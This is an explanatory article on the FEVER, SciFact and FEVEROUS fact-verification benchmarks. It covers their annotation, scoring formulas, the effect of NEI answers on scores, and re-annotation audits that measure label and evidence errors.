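Nobody checked this assumption by reading the distractors against the claims. It is reasonable, but authors often cite one or two papers as examples and leave out others that found the same thing. A paper cited elsewhere for its method could also report the same finding. If the corpus consists only of cited papers and distractors, about 4,400 of its 5,183 abstracts are distractors. Annotators judged far less than 0.1% of the 7.3 million possible claim-abstract pairs, and later work found evidence for the same claims outside the original corpus.

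### The finished dataset

SciFact's 1,409 claims fall into three folds.

| Fold | Supported | NoInfo | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 332 | 304 | 173 | 809 |
| Development | 124 | 112 | 64 | 300 |
| Test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| All | 556 | 516 | 337 | 1,409 |

SciFact labels pairs of claims and abstracts, but the table can give counts of claims because no claim has conflicting evidence. Refuted claims make up 21% of the training set and a third of the test set, which, like FEVER's, has equal numbers of each label.

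Most claims (1,278, or 91%) have one cited abstract. At the other extreme, a claim about how cancer cells form the structures they use to invade tissue has five, but annotators found evidence in only one of them. Across the dataset, 63% of the cited abstracts contain evidence. The other 37% aren't necessarily careless citations, because the finding may be in the body of the paper.

Of SciFact's 1,645 rationales, 1,542 (94%) are a single sentence and the other 103 are two or three sentences. In FEVER, about 83% of evidence sets are a single sentence. Part of the difference comes from dropping the supplemental sentences, which would have lengthened many of SciFact's rationales.

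AI2 withholds the test labels, so researchers submit their predictions to a leaderboard for scoring. Because the dataset is small, AI2 also offers a second division of the data into five folds for cross-validation, in which each fold is used once for testing while a model trains on the other four.

SciFact's original splits do not keep related claims together. The Hugging Face copy includes the claim "1 in 5 million in UK have abnormal PrP positivity" (a sign of infection with variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease), labelled Refuted. The development set has a version with the rate 1 in 2,000, labelled Supported by the same sentence of the same abstract. The refuted version must come from the training data, because it isn't in the development set and the public test claims have no labels. A system can therefore be trained on the evidence for a development claim. FEVER prevents this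 for the Wikipedia page a claim was written from by putting all claims from that page in the same split.

### FEVER and SciFact compared

| | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 185,445 | 1,409 |
| Starting point for a claim | A Wikipedia sentence | A sentence that cites a paper |
| Could the writer see the evidence? | Yes, the source sentence | No |
| Main source of false claims | Mutations by the annotators | Negations by an expert |
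| Annotators | 50 trained native speakers of American English | Life sciences students and NLP experts |
| Corpus | 5.4 million Wikipedia pages (introductions) | 5,183 abstracts |
| What the label describes | The claim | One claim paired with one abstract |
| Evidence across documents | Needed for about 12% of claims | Never needed |

Wadden and colleagues call SciFact's claims natural and FEVER's synthetic. This is true of the claims taken directly from citances, which record what scientists thought worth saying about a paper, but much less true of the Refuted claims. In both datasets, someone wrote most of these by altering a statement that was probably true. Since no scientist had to believe the altered version, it may not resemble the mistakes people make about research.

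The annotators' expertise affects what counts as evidence. FEVER's annotators had to cite a sentence for any outside fact, such as the dates of a star sign, but SciFact's annotators could supply such knowledge themselves. In one example in the SciFact guide, the claim and abstract use different names for the drug tirasemtiv. The guide's writer looked up the name online and counted the abstract as full support, though nothing in it links the two names. A SciFact system therefore needs some biomedical knowledge that the corpus doesn't contain.

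The two teams also treated numbers differently. In FEVER, a claim that someone won three Academy Awards is Supported by evidence that they won five. In SciFact, evidence that 150,000 Americans have asthma contradicts a claim that 20,000 do, although the claim is technically true according to the guide. A classifier trained on one dataset can therefore learn to handle numbers in a way that counts as an error on the other.

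SciFact's small test set makes its scores less precise than FEVER's. Wadden and colleagues randomly resampled the 300 test claims 10,000 times and found that their baseline's F1 had a standard deviation of about three points. For a score near 50% on FEVER's original test set of 9,999 claims, the standard deviation is about half a point. A two-point difference between systems would therefore be clear on FEVER but could easily be due to chance on SciFact.

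A few hundred claims from the right field can be more useful for training than a large dataset from another. Wadden and colleagues trained their baseline's sentence selector on each dataset and tested both versions on SciFact. The version trained on SciFact had an F1 of 72.1, against 48.4 for the one trained on FEVER. Given the correct sentences, the label predictor was most accurate when trained on FEVER and then SciFact (81.9%), compared with 75.7% for SciFact alone and 67.6% for FEVER alone.

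SciFact's NoInfo label means only that the cited abstract doesn't settle the claim, whereas FEVER's NEI label means that an annotator looked in Wikipedia and found nothing that settled it. Two claims labeled NoInfo in SciFact's development set are "Aspirin inhibits the production of PGE2", which is textbook pharmacology, and "Arterioles have a larger lumen diameter than venules", which is false.

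SciFact's NoInfo label makes training easier than FEVER's NEI label because each NoInfo claim comes with text for the classifier to read. The text is an abstract that a scientist cited in connection with the claim, and a person has read it and found no evidence. The label does not cover the other abstracts.

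## How the answer and its evidence are scored

FEVER scores each claim as 1 or 0, and a system's overall score is the share of claims that score 1. SciFact has four scores, which count correct abstracts or correct sentences across all the claims. Both benchmarks compare a system's sentences with the annotators' sentences, but they treat partial evidence, extra sentences and "not enough info" (NEI) claims differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

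### The FEVER score

For a given claim, let y be the annotated label and ŷ the system's label. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the annotated evidence sets, and P the first five sentences that the system returned. The claim earns its point if:

ŷ = y, and either y = NEI or some Eⱼ ⊆ P

Unless the label is NEI, the second condition requires P to contain every sentence of at least one evidence set. Label accuracy uses only the first condition, so a system's FEVER score is never higher than its label accuracy.

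The claim about the Rodney King riots needs two sentences as evidence, one about the riots and one about Los Angeles County. If a system answers Supported but returns only the sentence about the riots, its label accuracy goes up, but it earns nothing towards the FEVER score. A comment in *scorer.py*, a copy of the scoring program, describes incomplete groups of evidence as "worthless". If the system returns both sentences and three irrelevant ones, it earns the full point.

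According to its documentation, sheffieldnlp's *FEVER Scorer*, the official scoring program, drops all evidence after the fifth sentence without penalty. This cap keeps systems from getting credit for returning whole pages. It also makes the order of the sentences matter, because a required sentence in sixth place earns nothing. Extra sentences within the first five don't lower the FEVER score, so returning fewer than five doesn't help a system on that measure.

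The program also reports the precision and recall of the evidence, leaving out NEI claims. Precision is the share of returned sentences that appear in any evidence set, averaged over claims, and recall is the share of claims with at least one complete set. In the documentation's example, there are two claims, and each needs two evidence sentences. A system labels both claims correctly. It returns one of the needed sentences for the first claim, and both needed sentences plus an irrelevant one for the second. Its label accuracy is 1, and its FEVER score and recall are both 0.5. Its precision is the average of 1 and 2/3, or 0.83, because a needed sentence counts even when the other is missing. If a system returns no sentences for a claim, its precision on that claim is 1, so a system can have high precision while finding evidence for few claims.

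These rules affected the ranking in the 2018 competition. According to Thorne and colleagues, the team Papelo had by far the highest evidence precision (92.18%) and the highest evidence F1 (64.85%), but came fourth with a FEVER score of 57.36%. The TU Darmstadt team came third with 61.58%. Its evidence precision was only 23.61%, but its recall was 85.19%, compared with Papelo's 50.02%.

Recall also sets a ceiling on the FEVER score. A third of the test claims are NEI and need no evidence, so a system with perfect labels would score:

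1/3 + 2/3 × recall

The competition's winner had a recall of 70.91%, so the highest score it could have reached was 80.6%. It scored 64.21%. It lost about 19 points because it had not found complete evidence, and another 16 because it mislabeled claims that it had evidence for or that needed none. The baseline lost about 35 points for the first reason and 38 for the second.

### Always answering NEI

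A program that always answers NEI labels about a third of FEVER's test claims correctly, and because NEI needs no evidence, its FEVER score is also 33.33%. Thorne and colleagues' baseline scored lower, at 31.87% on the original test set. Guessing labels at random without returning evidence would score about 11%, since only an NEI guess on an NEI claim earns a point.

On the competition's test set, 19 of the 23 teams beat the baseline's score of 27.45%. Eight teams scored below 33.33%, including four that beat the baseline. The team in 16th place scored 30.20% with an evidence recall of 0.01%, so practically all of its points came from NEI claims. The team in 18th place had the highest evidence recall, 86.07%, but scored only 28.67%. Its label accuracy was exactly 33.33%, which suggests that it gave every claim the same label, either Supported or Refuted.

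Unlike a program that always answers NEI, the baseline verified some claims with correct evidence. But beating the baseline meant little on the early leaderboard, because a system that verified nothing could score in the low thirties. Higher scores are easier to interpret, because NEI claims can contribute at most 33.33 points. At least 31 of the winner's 64 points came from claims for which it found complete evidence.

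The scoring also gives systems a reason to answer NEI when their evidence may be incomplete. Suppose a system assigns a claim a 60% chance of being Supported and a 35% chance of being NEI, and its five sentences contain a complete evidence set for half of Supported claims. Answering Supported earns a point with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and answering NEI earns one with probability 0.35, so the system should answer NEI even though it assigns a higher probability to Supported.

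The baseline's FEVER score depended on how it handled NEI claims in training. These claims have no evidence sentences, so Thorne and colleagues trained one version of the classifier with a sentence from the page closest to each claim, and the other with a random sentence from Wikipedia. Random sentences are usually unrelated to the claim, so the second classifier learned little about the sentences a search normally returns, which are related to the claim but may neither support nor refute it. It tended to label NEI claims Supported or Refuted. On the development set, the two versions had similar label accuracy (52.09% and 50.37%), but their FEVER scores were 32.57% and 23.53%. Both used the same search, so the nine-point gap came from which claims each of them labelled correctly.

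### SciFact's four measures

SciFact evaluates a claim against many abstracts, and a system decides which of them to return. Wadden and colleagues defined two measures that count abstracts and two that count sentences:

- **Abstract level, label only.** An abstract is correct if the annotators marked it as evidence for the claim and the system gives it the right label.
- **Abstract level, label and rationale.** The system's sentences must also include at least one complete rationale. A system may submit up to three sentences for each abstract.
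- **Sentence level, selection only.** A sentence is correct if it belongs to a rationale and the system also returned the rest of that rationale. The system must also have labelled the abstract Supported or Refuted.
- **Sentence level, selection and label.** The abstract's label must also be right.

Each measure is an F1 score. SciFact adds up the correct, returned and annotated items over all claims before calculating precision and recall, so a claim with several evidence abstracts carries more weight than a claim with one. FEVER calculates evidence precision and recall for each claim, then averages them over claims.

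The three-sentence limit applies only at the abstract level, where extra sentences would otherwise not be penalized. No rationale in SciFact is longer than three sentences, so the limit never excludes a complete one. The sentence-level measures have no limit because every extra sentence lowers precision.

Suppose an abstract has two rationales, {s3} and {s5, s6}, and a system gives it the right label and returns {s3, s5}. The abstract counts as correct on both abstract-level measures, because the returned sentences include all of {s3}. At the sentence level, s3 is correct but s5 is not, because s6 is missing:

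precision = 1/2

recall = 1/3

F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

If the system had returned only s3, its precision would have been 1 and its F1 0.5. Adding s5 lowered F1 to 0.4, although an annotator had marked that sentence as part of a valid rationale. If the system had returned the same two sentences with the wrong label, it would still have scored 0.4 for selection but zero on the other three measures.

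AI2's leaderboard lists all four measures for each system. VeriSci is the baseline that Wadden and colleagues published.

| System | Sentences: selection | Sentences: selection and label | Abstracts: label | Abstracts: label and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSci, trained on FEVER only | 32.51 | 26.90 | 48.21 | 36.41 |
| VeriSci | 46.11 | 39.53 | 47.40 | 46.50 |
| RANLI + MultiVerS | 74.25 | 46.34 | 49.54 | 49.08 |
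| MultiVerS | 74.25 | 67.21 | 72.48 | 71.10 |

When only the abstract's label counts, the version of VeriSci trained on FEVER scores slightly higher than the standard version. When the system must also return a complete rationale, the FEVER-trained version's score falls about 12 points and the standard version's falls only one. The FEVER-trained version often found the right abstract and gave the right label but could not show which sentences justified it.

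MultiVerS and RANLI + MultiVerS differ in the opposite way. They have identical precision and recall for selecting sentences, so they almost certainly selected the same ones, but RANLI + MultiVerS labelled far fewer abstracts correctly.

The organisers of *SCIVER*, a 2021 competition on SciFact, reported the two measures that require both a correct label and correct sentences. In *Overview and Insights from the SCIVER Shared Task on Scientific Claim Verification*, Wadden and Lo (2021) found that systems ranked similarly on both, though the top two swapped places. VerT5erini led on sentences, with an F1 of 63.40 against 60.94 for ParagraphJoint, which led on abstracts by 67.16 to 66.95. ParagraphJoint had higher precision and VerT5erini had higher recall. The gap on abstracts is far smaller than the three-point standard deviation that Wadden and colleagues measured for their baseline on this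 test set, so SCIVER had no clear winner at that level.

### Three ways to treat NEI

FEVEROUS, the later dataset with evidence in tables as well as text, closed the gap that lets a system score on FEVER without evidence. As Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, explain, its scoring program requires a complete annotated group of evidence even when the label is NEI. SciFact has no points for NoInfo answers at all. If a system labels an abstract NoInfo, it leaves that abstract out of its submission. For the abstract-level measure with rationales, Chen and Li write the score as:

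F1 = 2C / (P + R)

Here C is the number of abstracts with the right label and a complete rationale, P is the number of abstracts the system submitted, and R is the number of abstracts the annotators marked as evidence. The formula does not count correct NoInfo answers, which help only by keeping P small.

| | Evidence needed for a correct NEI answer | What the answer earns | Score for always answering NEI |
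|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | None | One point | 33.33% |
| FEVEROUS | One complete annotated group | One point | 0 if the system returns no evidence |
| SciFact | None | Nothing directly | 0 |

Label accuracy also depends on how common NEI is. Chen and Li withheld the evidence from the language model Qwen3-8B on a small sample from each benchmark, and it answered NEI every time. Its accuracy was 39.1% on FEVER, 1.6% on FEVEROUS and 83.9% on SciFact, where most pairs of a claim and a retrieved abstract are unrelated. A system can therefore reach 84% accuracy on SciFact pairs without finding any evidence, which is why SciFact uses F1.

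On FEVEROUS, by contrast, a system gains little by answering NEI, because only 501 of the 7,890 development claims have that label. Chen and Li retrospectively evaluated a rule that changed a system's answer to NEI whenever the average probability that four models gave to NEI was at least 0.23. The rule changed 595 answers and raised macro-F1 from 49.34 to 54.16. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of the three labels, so the rare NEI counts as much as the others. But accuracy fell from 72.05% to 69.01%, and the joint score for labels and evidence fell from 35.16% to 34.78%.

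### How much of a gain comes from the evidence

A joint score can go up because a system labels claims better, because it returns better evidence, or because correct labels and correct evidence occur together on more claims. Chen and Li started from a published comparison on FEVEROUS, in which UnifEE beat the older system DCUF by 9.09 points on the joint score but by only 0.76 points in label accuracy. They asked how much of such a gain remains if the labels stay the same.

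Chen and Li trained four copies of DeBERTa, a language model often used for classification, to label claims using DCUF's evidence. Each copy then labelled the 7,890 development claims twice, once with DCUF's evidence and once with UnifEE's. Chen and Li saved the labels, so they could score each set with either system's evidence. The table gives the average strict score, which is the share of claims with the right label and a complete annotated group of evidence.

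| Labels based on | Scored with DCUF's evidence | Scored with UnifEE's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DCUF's evidence | 32.41 | 40.33 |
| UnifEE's evidence | 32.94 | 42.02 |

The strict score rose from 32.41 to 42.02, a gain of 9.61 points (95% interval 8.77 to 10.43). Label accuracy rose by 1.96 points, from 68.09% to 70.05%. The other two entries in the results table separate the effect of the new evidence from that of the new labels. Keeping DCUF's labels and changing only the evidence passed to the scoring program raises the strict score by 7.92 points, and updating the labels then adds 1.69. In the reverse order, the new labels add 0.53 points and the new evidence adds 9.08. The sentences and table cells submitted for scoring therefore account for between 82% and 94% of the gain.

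The two orders give different answers because a claim needs both a correct label and complete evidence to score. A better label adds nothing to the score if the evidence is incomplete, and DCUF's evidence was complete for only 43.22% of claims, compared with 55.07% for UnifEE's. Multiplying this 11.85-point improvement by the original label accuracy of 68.09% gives 8.07 points, close to the actual gain of 7.92. With the new labels, the same calculation gives 8.30, but the actual gain is 9.08. The labels based on UnifEE's evidence were right more often than average on the claims where that evidence had become complete.

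All four copies of the classifier were trained on DCUF's evidence, so they may have used UnifEE's evidence less well than a classifier trained on it would have. None of them ever predicted NEI, so the 501 NEI claims scored zero in every cell, and the whole gain came from Supported and Refuted claims. The size of the split might be different for a system that predicts all three labels well.

Chen and Li then ran a broader experiment with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,000 claims from FEVER, 2,000 from FEVEROUS and SciFact's 300 development claims. They ordered the same candidate evidence either with BM25, which ranks text by the words it shares with the claim, or with BGE, a neural model that reads the claim and the text together. The table shows the gain from switching from BM25 to BGE, averaged over the experiment's settings. Gains are in points of strict score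 for FEVER and FEVEROUS, and in points of abstract-level F1 with rationales for SciFact.

| Benchmark | Model | Total gain | Evidence gain, BM25 labels | Evidence gain, BGE labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Qwen | 4.20 | 2.45 | 3.26 |
| FEVER | Llama | 1.92 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| FEVEROUS | Qwen | 5.70 | 4.19 | 5.49 |
| FEVEROUS | Llama | 5.39 | 3.92 | 4.97 |
| SciFact | Qwen | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
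| SciFact | Llama | 0.95 | 1.78 | 1.51 |

On FEVER, most of Qwen's gain came from the new evidence. All of Llama's gain did, since its new labels slightly lowered its score. On SciFact, the gains were small, and the new labels lowered both models' scores. The new evidence therefore raised scores on all three benchmarks, but the large gain with trained classifiers on FEVEROUS doesn't indicate how large the effect is on FEVER or SciFact.

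Chen and Li ran this second experiment mainly to test whether the evidence gain depends on how much text a model reads. When they raised the limit on evidence from 256 to 2,048 tokens, the gain with BM25 labels grew by 3.84 points for Qwen and 3.10 for Llama on FEVEROUS. On FEVER it grew by 1.17 and 0.34 points, and on SciFact by 0.16 and 0.96. Before the main runs, they had decided to call an effect replicated only if it reached two points for both models on at least two benchmarks, including SciFact. The effect reached two points for both models only on FEVEROUS, and they recorded the result as mixed.

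Part of the explanation is that the longer limit added different amounts of evidence. At 256 tokens, the models received about 5% of the candidate material for FEVEROUS, 30% for FEVER and 65% for SciFact. At 2,048 tokens, they received 44%, 100% and 100%. SciFact is also too small for a firm conclusion. Llama's interval there runs from -0.63 to 3.17, which is consistent with no effect or with one as large as on FEVEROUS.

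More text did not always help either. With BGE's evidence, Qwen's score on FEVER fell from 48.55 to 46.73 at the longer limit, even though the part of the gain due to evidence grew. Chen and Li recommend that researchers comparing two sources of evidence save the labels and evidence from both, so that two more runs of the scoring program can fill in the whole table. A leaderboard that keeps only final scores doesn't have enough information for this.

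### Matching sentences is not judging relevance

All of these scores depend on sentence identifiers. FEVER's scoring program compares the page name and line number of each predicted sentence with those that annotators recorded, and never compares the text. Chen and Li call evidence "eligible" if it contains an annotated group, and they distinguish this from evidence that is relevant to the claim and from evidence that the model has read.

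A relevant sentence that no annotator recorded earns no credit. The 9.61-point gain in Chen and Li's first experiment mostly reflects how much more often UnifEE's output contained the annotated evidence groups. Nobody judged whether readers would find its evidence better.

Because the evidence must include a complete annotated group, a single missing sentence can also lose the whole point. One FEVEROUS claim about Mizmaar, a band whose second album came out in 2007, has an annotated group of four sentences. Qwen correctly answered Supported with both orderings of the evidence. BM25's five sentences included all four, so the claim earned a point. BGE's five included only three, so the claim earned nothing. A reader of those three sentences might have found most of the claim well supported, but the score is the same as for five sentences about another subject.

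A system can also earn credit for sentences that played no part in its answer. In the table for the trained classifiers, the score of 40.33 combines labels based on DCUF's evidence with evidence from UnifEE. The classifiers were not given UnifEE's evidence when they chose those labels, yet the combination scored nearly eight points higher than the same labels with DCUF's evidence. This can also happen within an ordinary submission, since Chen and Li's classifiers receive at most eight pieces of evidence, while FEVEROUS allows a system to submit five sentences and 25 table cells. The scoring program counts an annotated group in full even if the classifier did not receive all of it.

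## Re-annotation studies: how complete and how accurate the evidence labels are

FEVER and SciFact score systems against sentences that annotators recorded, so errors in those records cause errors in the scores. An annotated claim can have three problems: its label may be wrong, its label may be right but sentences that would justify it may be missing from the record, or careful people may disagree about it. In the third case, any single label is partly a convention, as with the FEVER claim about Rogue and Canadian comic books.

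When a claim's label is wrong, a system that answers correctly loses the point. When the annotators missed some of the evidence, a system loses the point only if it returned the missed sentences without also returning a complete recorded evidence set. Disputed claims favour systems that have learned the annotators' habits.

### Missing evidence in FEVER

To measure how much evidence their annotators had missed, Thorne and colleagues gave a random 1% of the data, roughly 1,850 claims, to experts they called super-annotators. These experts had no suggested time limit and were told to search all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Measured against the experts' lists, the regular annotators had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%, meaning that nearly all the evidence they chose was valid but they missed more than a quarter of what the experts found.

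Of the roughly 25 people who worked on labelling, all but two had a precision above 90%, and all but nine had a recall above 70%. Most of the low recall came from claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which a super-annotator added 34 sentences. Claims like that probably do little harm to scores, because the first sentence of a person's page usually gives their profession and most systems will return it. It is a bigger problem when a claim has two valid sentences on different pages and only one was recorded. The overall recall figure doesn't separate the two cases. It is also relative to what the super-annotators found, and they may have missed sentences too.

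Thorne and colleagues read through a sample of 961 test claims on which the baseline system had been marked wrong for its label or its evidence. In 210 of them (21.85%), the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had not recorded. The researchers had expected something like this from the recall of 72%.

That share gives a rough upper limit on how much the missing evidence lowered the baseline's score. The baseline failed on 68.13% of the test claims, so if the sample was representative, it had found new evidence for about 15% of all test claims. Counting that evidence would raise its score from the reported 31.87% to at most about 47%. The actual increase must be smaller, because a claim earns a point only if the label is also right, and the baseline had the right label in 274 of the 961 cases. If the new evidence were spread evenly over right and wrong labels, the increase would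 be about four points. It is probably somewhat larger, since a classifier should do better when it has valid evidence to read.

Thorne and colleagues accepted that they could not make the evidence complete. They argued that the annotations were still useful for scoring systems automatically during development, but that a more reliable evaluation would have people judge the sentences the scoring program had counted as wrong. The organisers of the 2018 competition then tried this on its test set.

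### The annotation after the 2018 competition

Thorne and colleagues sampled from the 18,846 test claims, out of 19,998, that at least one system had got wrong. A claim's chance of selection was proportional to the number of systems that had got it wrong. They also sampled from the evidence that systems had returned for each claim, favouring systems with high FEVER scores because their evidence was more likely to be good. Three of the organisers and volunteers from the competing teams then used the original guidelines to judge whether the sampled sentences supported or refuted the claim.

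By the time the organisers described the competition, they had 1,003 annotations on 618 claims. For claims labelled Supported or Refuted, the volunteers had found 308 new evidence sets, of which 280 were single sentences and 28 were groups of two or more. They had also found evidence that supported 44 claims labelled NEI and refuted another 43. Only three claims had been wrongly labelled Supported or Refuted.

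The gap between 87 and three is unsurprising, because each Supported or Refuted label came with a sentence that anyone could check, while one sentence of good evidence was enough to overturn an NEI label. Under the original labels, a system that found no evidence for those 87 claims and answered NEI received full credit.

The 14% rate of wrong NEI labels in the sample (87 of 618) is not a reliable estimate of the rate among all claims, because the organisers chose claims that many systems had failed on, and a wrong label is one reason many systems fail. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims have a wrong label, that 20 systems fail on each of those, and that 10 systems fail on each of the other 950. In a draw weighted by failures, the mislabelled claims have a total weight of 50 × 20 = 1,000 and the others have 950 × 10 = 9,500. About 9.5% of the sample would be mislabelled, nearly twice the true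 rate of 5%.

The same weighting inflates the number of new evidence sets, since missing evidence also makes systems fail. Dividing each finding by its claim's chance of selection could correct for this, but the published totals don't include the number of failures per claim. The 1,152 claims that every system got right had no chance of selection.

If the volunteers were right, the counts mean that at least 1.3% of the 6,666 NEI claims in the test set have the wrong label. The true share is probably higher, because the volunteers had checked only a small part of the test set and seen only a sample of the evidence that systems returned for each claim.

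### Wrong labels in FEVER

A small check that Thorne and colleagues made before releasing FEVER is more useful for estimating the error rate. They annotated 227 examples themselves and found that 91.2% were correct in both label and evidence. Another 3% were badly written claims that nobody had flagged during labelling. Only four examples (1.8%) had the wrong label. They don't describe how they chose the examples, but even if the sample was random, it is small enough that the true rate of wrong labels could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.4%.

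Most of the faulty examples had the right label but too little evidence to justify it. This affects scores in the opposite way from missing evidence. If annotators recorded one sentence where two were needed, a system that returns that sentence with the right label gets full credit for incomplete evidence, while a system that judges the sentence insufficient and answers NEI gets none.

The analysis of the baseline's mistakes gave a similar figure for label accuracy. Of the 961 failures, the annotators had mislabeled 13 (1.35%). In another five, the system found evidence that contradicted the annotators' evidence, either because it had confused two things with the same name or because Wikipedia was inconsistent. The sample also contained 41 claims that broke the guidelines, including 11 that needed no evidence because they were true or false by their wording.

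Both checks probably miss some wrong NEI labels, because confirming an NEI label would require searching Wikipedia as thoroughly as the super-annotators did, while a Supported label can be confirmed by reading the recorded sentences. A label error rate of 1.8% hardly mattered for a baseline that failed on two thirds of the claims, but it could account for nearly a fifth of the failures of a system that failed on only 10%.

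Later researchers have reported individual errors. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), a paper about systems that correct false claims, gives two examples from its data, which derive from FEVER and SciFact. Neither is biomedical, so both presumably come from FEVER. In one, annotators had accepted the claim "A U.S. state is Phoenix, Arizona", which is false as worded because Phoenix is a city. The other is "Exit the King is by a man", which the paper counts as an error because the proper correction would name the playwright, Eugène Ionesco. But Ionesco was a man, so Supported is still the right label when the claim is used for verification, as in FEVER.

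### What SciFact's agreement figures cover

SciFact's label kappa of 0.75 came from 232 re-annotated pairs, about one in seven of all the pairs annotated. Wadden and colleagues also measured agreement on the evidence. They compared whether the two annotators had marked each sentence in an abstract as part of a rationale, which gave a kappa of 0.71.

The sentence-level agreement figure is fairly high for this kind of work. In BioMedSumm, an earlier biomedical dataset, experts had to find the passages of a full paper that a citation referred to, and their agreement was 21.7%. The two figures aren't on the same scale, but poor agreement on full papers was one reason Wadden and colleagues used abstracts.

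Agreement shows that two people working from the same guide reach similar answers, but those answers can be wrong. If the guide tells both of them to treat evidence about a special case as support for a general claim, they will do so, and kappa will go up. FEVER's comparison with super-annotators, which has no equivalent in SciFact, is a stronger test of correctness because the super-annotators had more time and searched more widely.

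The 232 pairs also all came from abstracts that the claim's source had cited, so even a perfect kappa would not show whether the distractor abstracts contain evidence. Finding such evidence requires checking abstracts outside the cited ones, as Wadden and colleagues later did with three professional annotators and a much larger corpus.

### Audits of SciFact that start from a model's disagreements

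Re-annotating a whole dataset is expensive, so recent audits use language models to pick out suspicious items and have people check only those. The most detailed audit of SciFact is *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). They built an AI agent that verifies claims by searching the web and reading papers, and ran it on the 188 claims labeled Supported or Refuted in SciFact's development set. It disagreed with the label on 29 of them, for an accuracy of 84.6% against the labels.

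They audited the 29 disagreements in two stages. The auditors first checked whether SciFact's own evidence justified its label, and decided that it did not in 12 cases. For the other 17, experts compared SciFact's rationale and abstract with the agent's reasoning and the abstract it had found, without knowing which was which. The experts weren't confident enough to decide seven of these cases. In the other ten, they preferred SciFact's side six times and the agent's four times.

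Huang and colleagues concluded that the agent's true accuracy was about 94.7%, or 178 of 188 claims. They counted the 159 claims on which the agent and the label agreed, the 12 with unconvincing evidence, and about seven of the remaining 17, assuming that experts would have preferred the agent in 40% of those cases. Counting only the four cases that experts decided in the agent's favour, instead of about seven, gives a total of 175, or 93.1%.

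Even 93.1% overstates how well the agent does SciFact's task. When an abstract doesn't justify a label, the correct SciFact label is usually NoInfo, so an unjustified label doesn't make the agent's verdict right. The audit could also only raise the agent's score, because nobody re-examined the 159 claims where the agent agreed with the label, and some of those labels may be wrong too.

The 12 cases, 6.4% of the 188 claims, are stronger evidence about the labels. One is "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer", which SciFact labels Supported. The abstract reports a Swedish study of the CHEK2 gene in 1,577 women with breast cancer and 1,513 without. It found no convincing link between the disease and common variants of the gene. But one rare mutation occurred in 0.7% of the women with breast cancer and 0.4% of those without, an odds ratio of 2.26 with a confidence interval from 0.99 to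 5.15. The abstract doesn't show that the gene as a whole has no association, and geneticists consider some CHEK2 mutations to increase risk.

Some of the other disagreements don't point to any fault in SciFact. One claim is that ADHD medications do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The cited abstract reports this, with a relative risk of 0.83 for current users, so Supported is the right label for the pair. The agent rejected the claim because newer studies with longer follow-up had found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, but SciFact's annotators were judging it only against the cited abstract.

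Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, kept the models to the given document, which is closer to SciFact's own task. They drew 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. SciFact was one of them, and so was HoVer, a dataset of Wikipedia claims that need several pieces of evidence, but FEVER was not. Their procedure had four steps:

- Four language models labelled every item, and the items on which at least one model disagreed with the human label (40%) went forward.
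- Three further checks, also by language models, tested whether the dissenting model's reasoning was complete, coherent and justified by the document. Only items that passed all three went forward, which left 344.
- Two of the paper's authors read the reasoning for each item and recorded whether it was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable. This took about four minutes per item.
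- If both thought the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they counted the original label as wrong. If both thought it incorrect and nothing debatable, they counted a model error. Everything else was ambiguous.

The result was 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 model errors. The wrong and ambiguous items made up about 16% of the 1,749 items.

SciFact did much better than average. It contributed 90 items, half labeled as supported by their document and half as not supported. The review found 42 supported, 47 not supported and one ambiguous, so at least two labels had changed from supported to not supported. In HoVer, 19 of 300 items were ambiguous.

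Seo and colleagues warn against reading these figures as error rates for the full datasets. Before the audit, they used a language model to remove statements that looked unverifiable, which discarded about 42% of the original examples. Nobody inspected the items on which all four models agreed with the human label. Seo and colleagues also merged Refuted and NoInfo into one category, so the audit would have missed any SciFact pair given one of those labels when the other was correct. Still, the low count for SciFact makes it unlikely that a large share of its labels are plainly wrong. Huang and colleagues' higher figure probably comes partly from a stricter view of when an abstract justifies a claim.

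Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, used language models instead of human annotators. They took 40 errors that systems had made on four datasets, including SciFact but not FEVER, which they excluded because of its size. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each sorted the errors into model errors, annotation mistakes and debatable cases. Each model classed 38% as annotation mistakes or debatable cases, and Usmanova and colleagues suggest that differences of less than about five points between systems could be label noise. However, the two models agreed on only 72% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.55. Forty errors across four datasets are also too few to say much about SciFact, and Usmanova and colleagues do not offer the 38% figure as an estimate for any dataset.

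### Claims on which careful people disagree

Even Seo and colleagues' own annotators often disagreed. In the first round, the two people reviewing an item agreed only 52.4% of the time. They then rechecked 171 items to separate mistakes from real differences of opinion, and 159 items remained ambiguous.

They sorted these cases by cause. In 37.7%, the document was incomplete or only hinted at the answer, for example by giving part of a person's name when the claim gave all of it. Another 29.6% involved wording with more than one meaning, and 20.1% needed knowledge that the document didn't contain. In 10.1%, it was unclear how exact a number had to be, such as whether 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000.

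FEVER and SciFact have rules for many of these situations, but their rules conflict, for instance on outside knowledge. One of Seo and colleagues' examples is a news story that requires the reader to know that "Red Devils" and "United" are names for the same football club. A SciFact annotator could supply a link of this kind, whereas a FEVER annotator would need a sentence that states it.

The CHEK2 claim may belong here too. The auditors found that the evidence didn't justify its label, but the annotator may have followed the guide. Someone who applied SciFact's rule about special cases to a negative finding could go from "common variants are not associated" to "the gene is not associated". Other annotators using the same guide would probably assign the same label.

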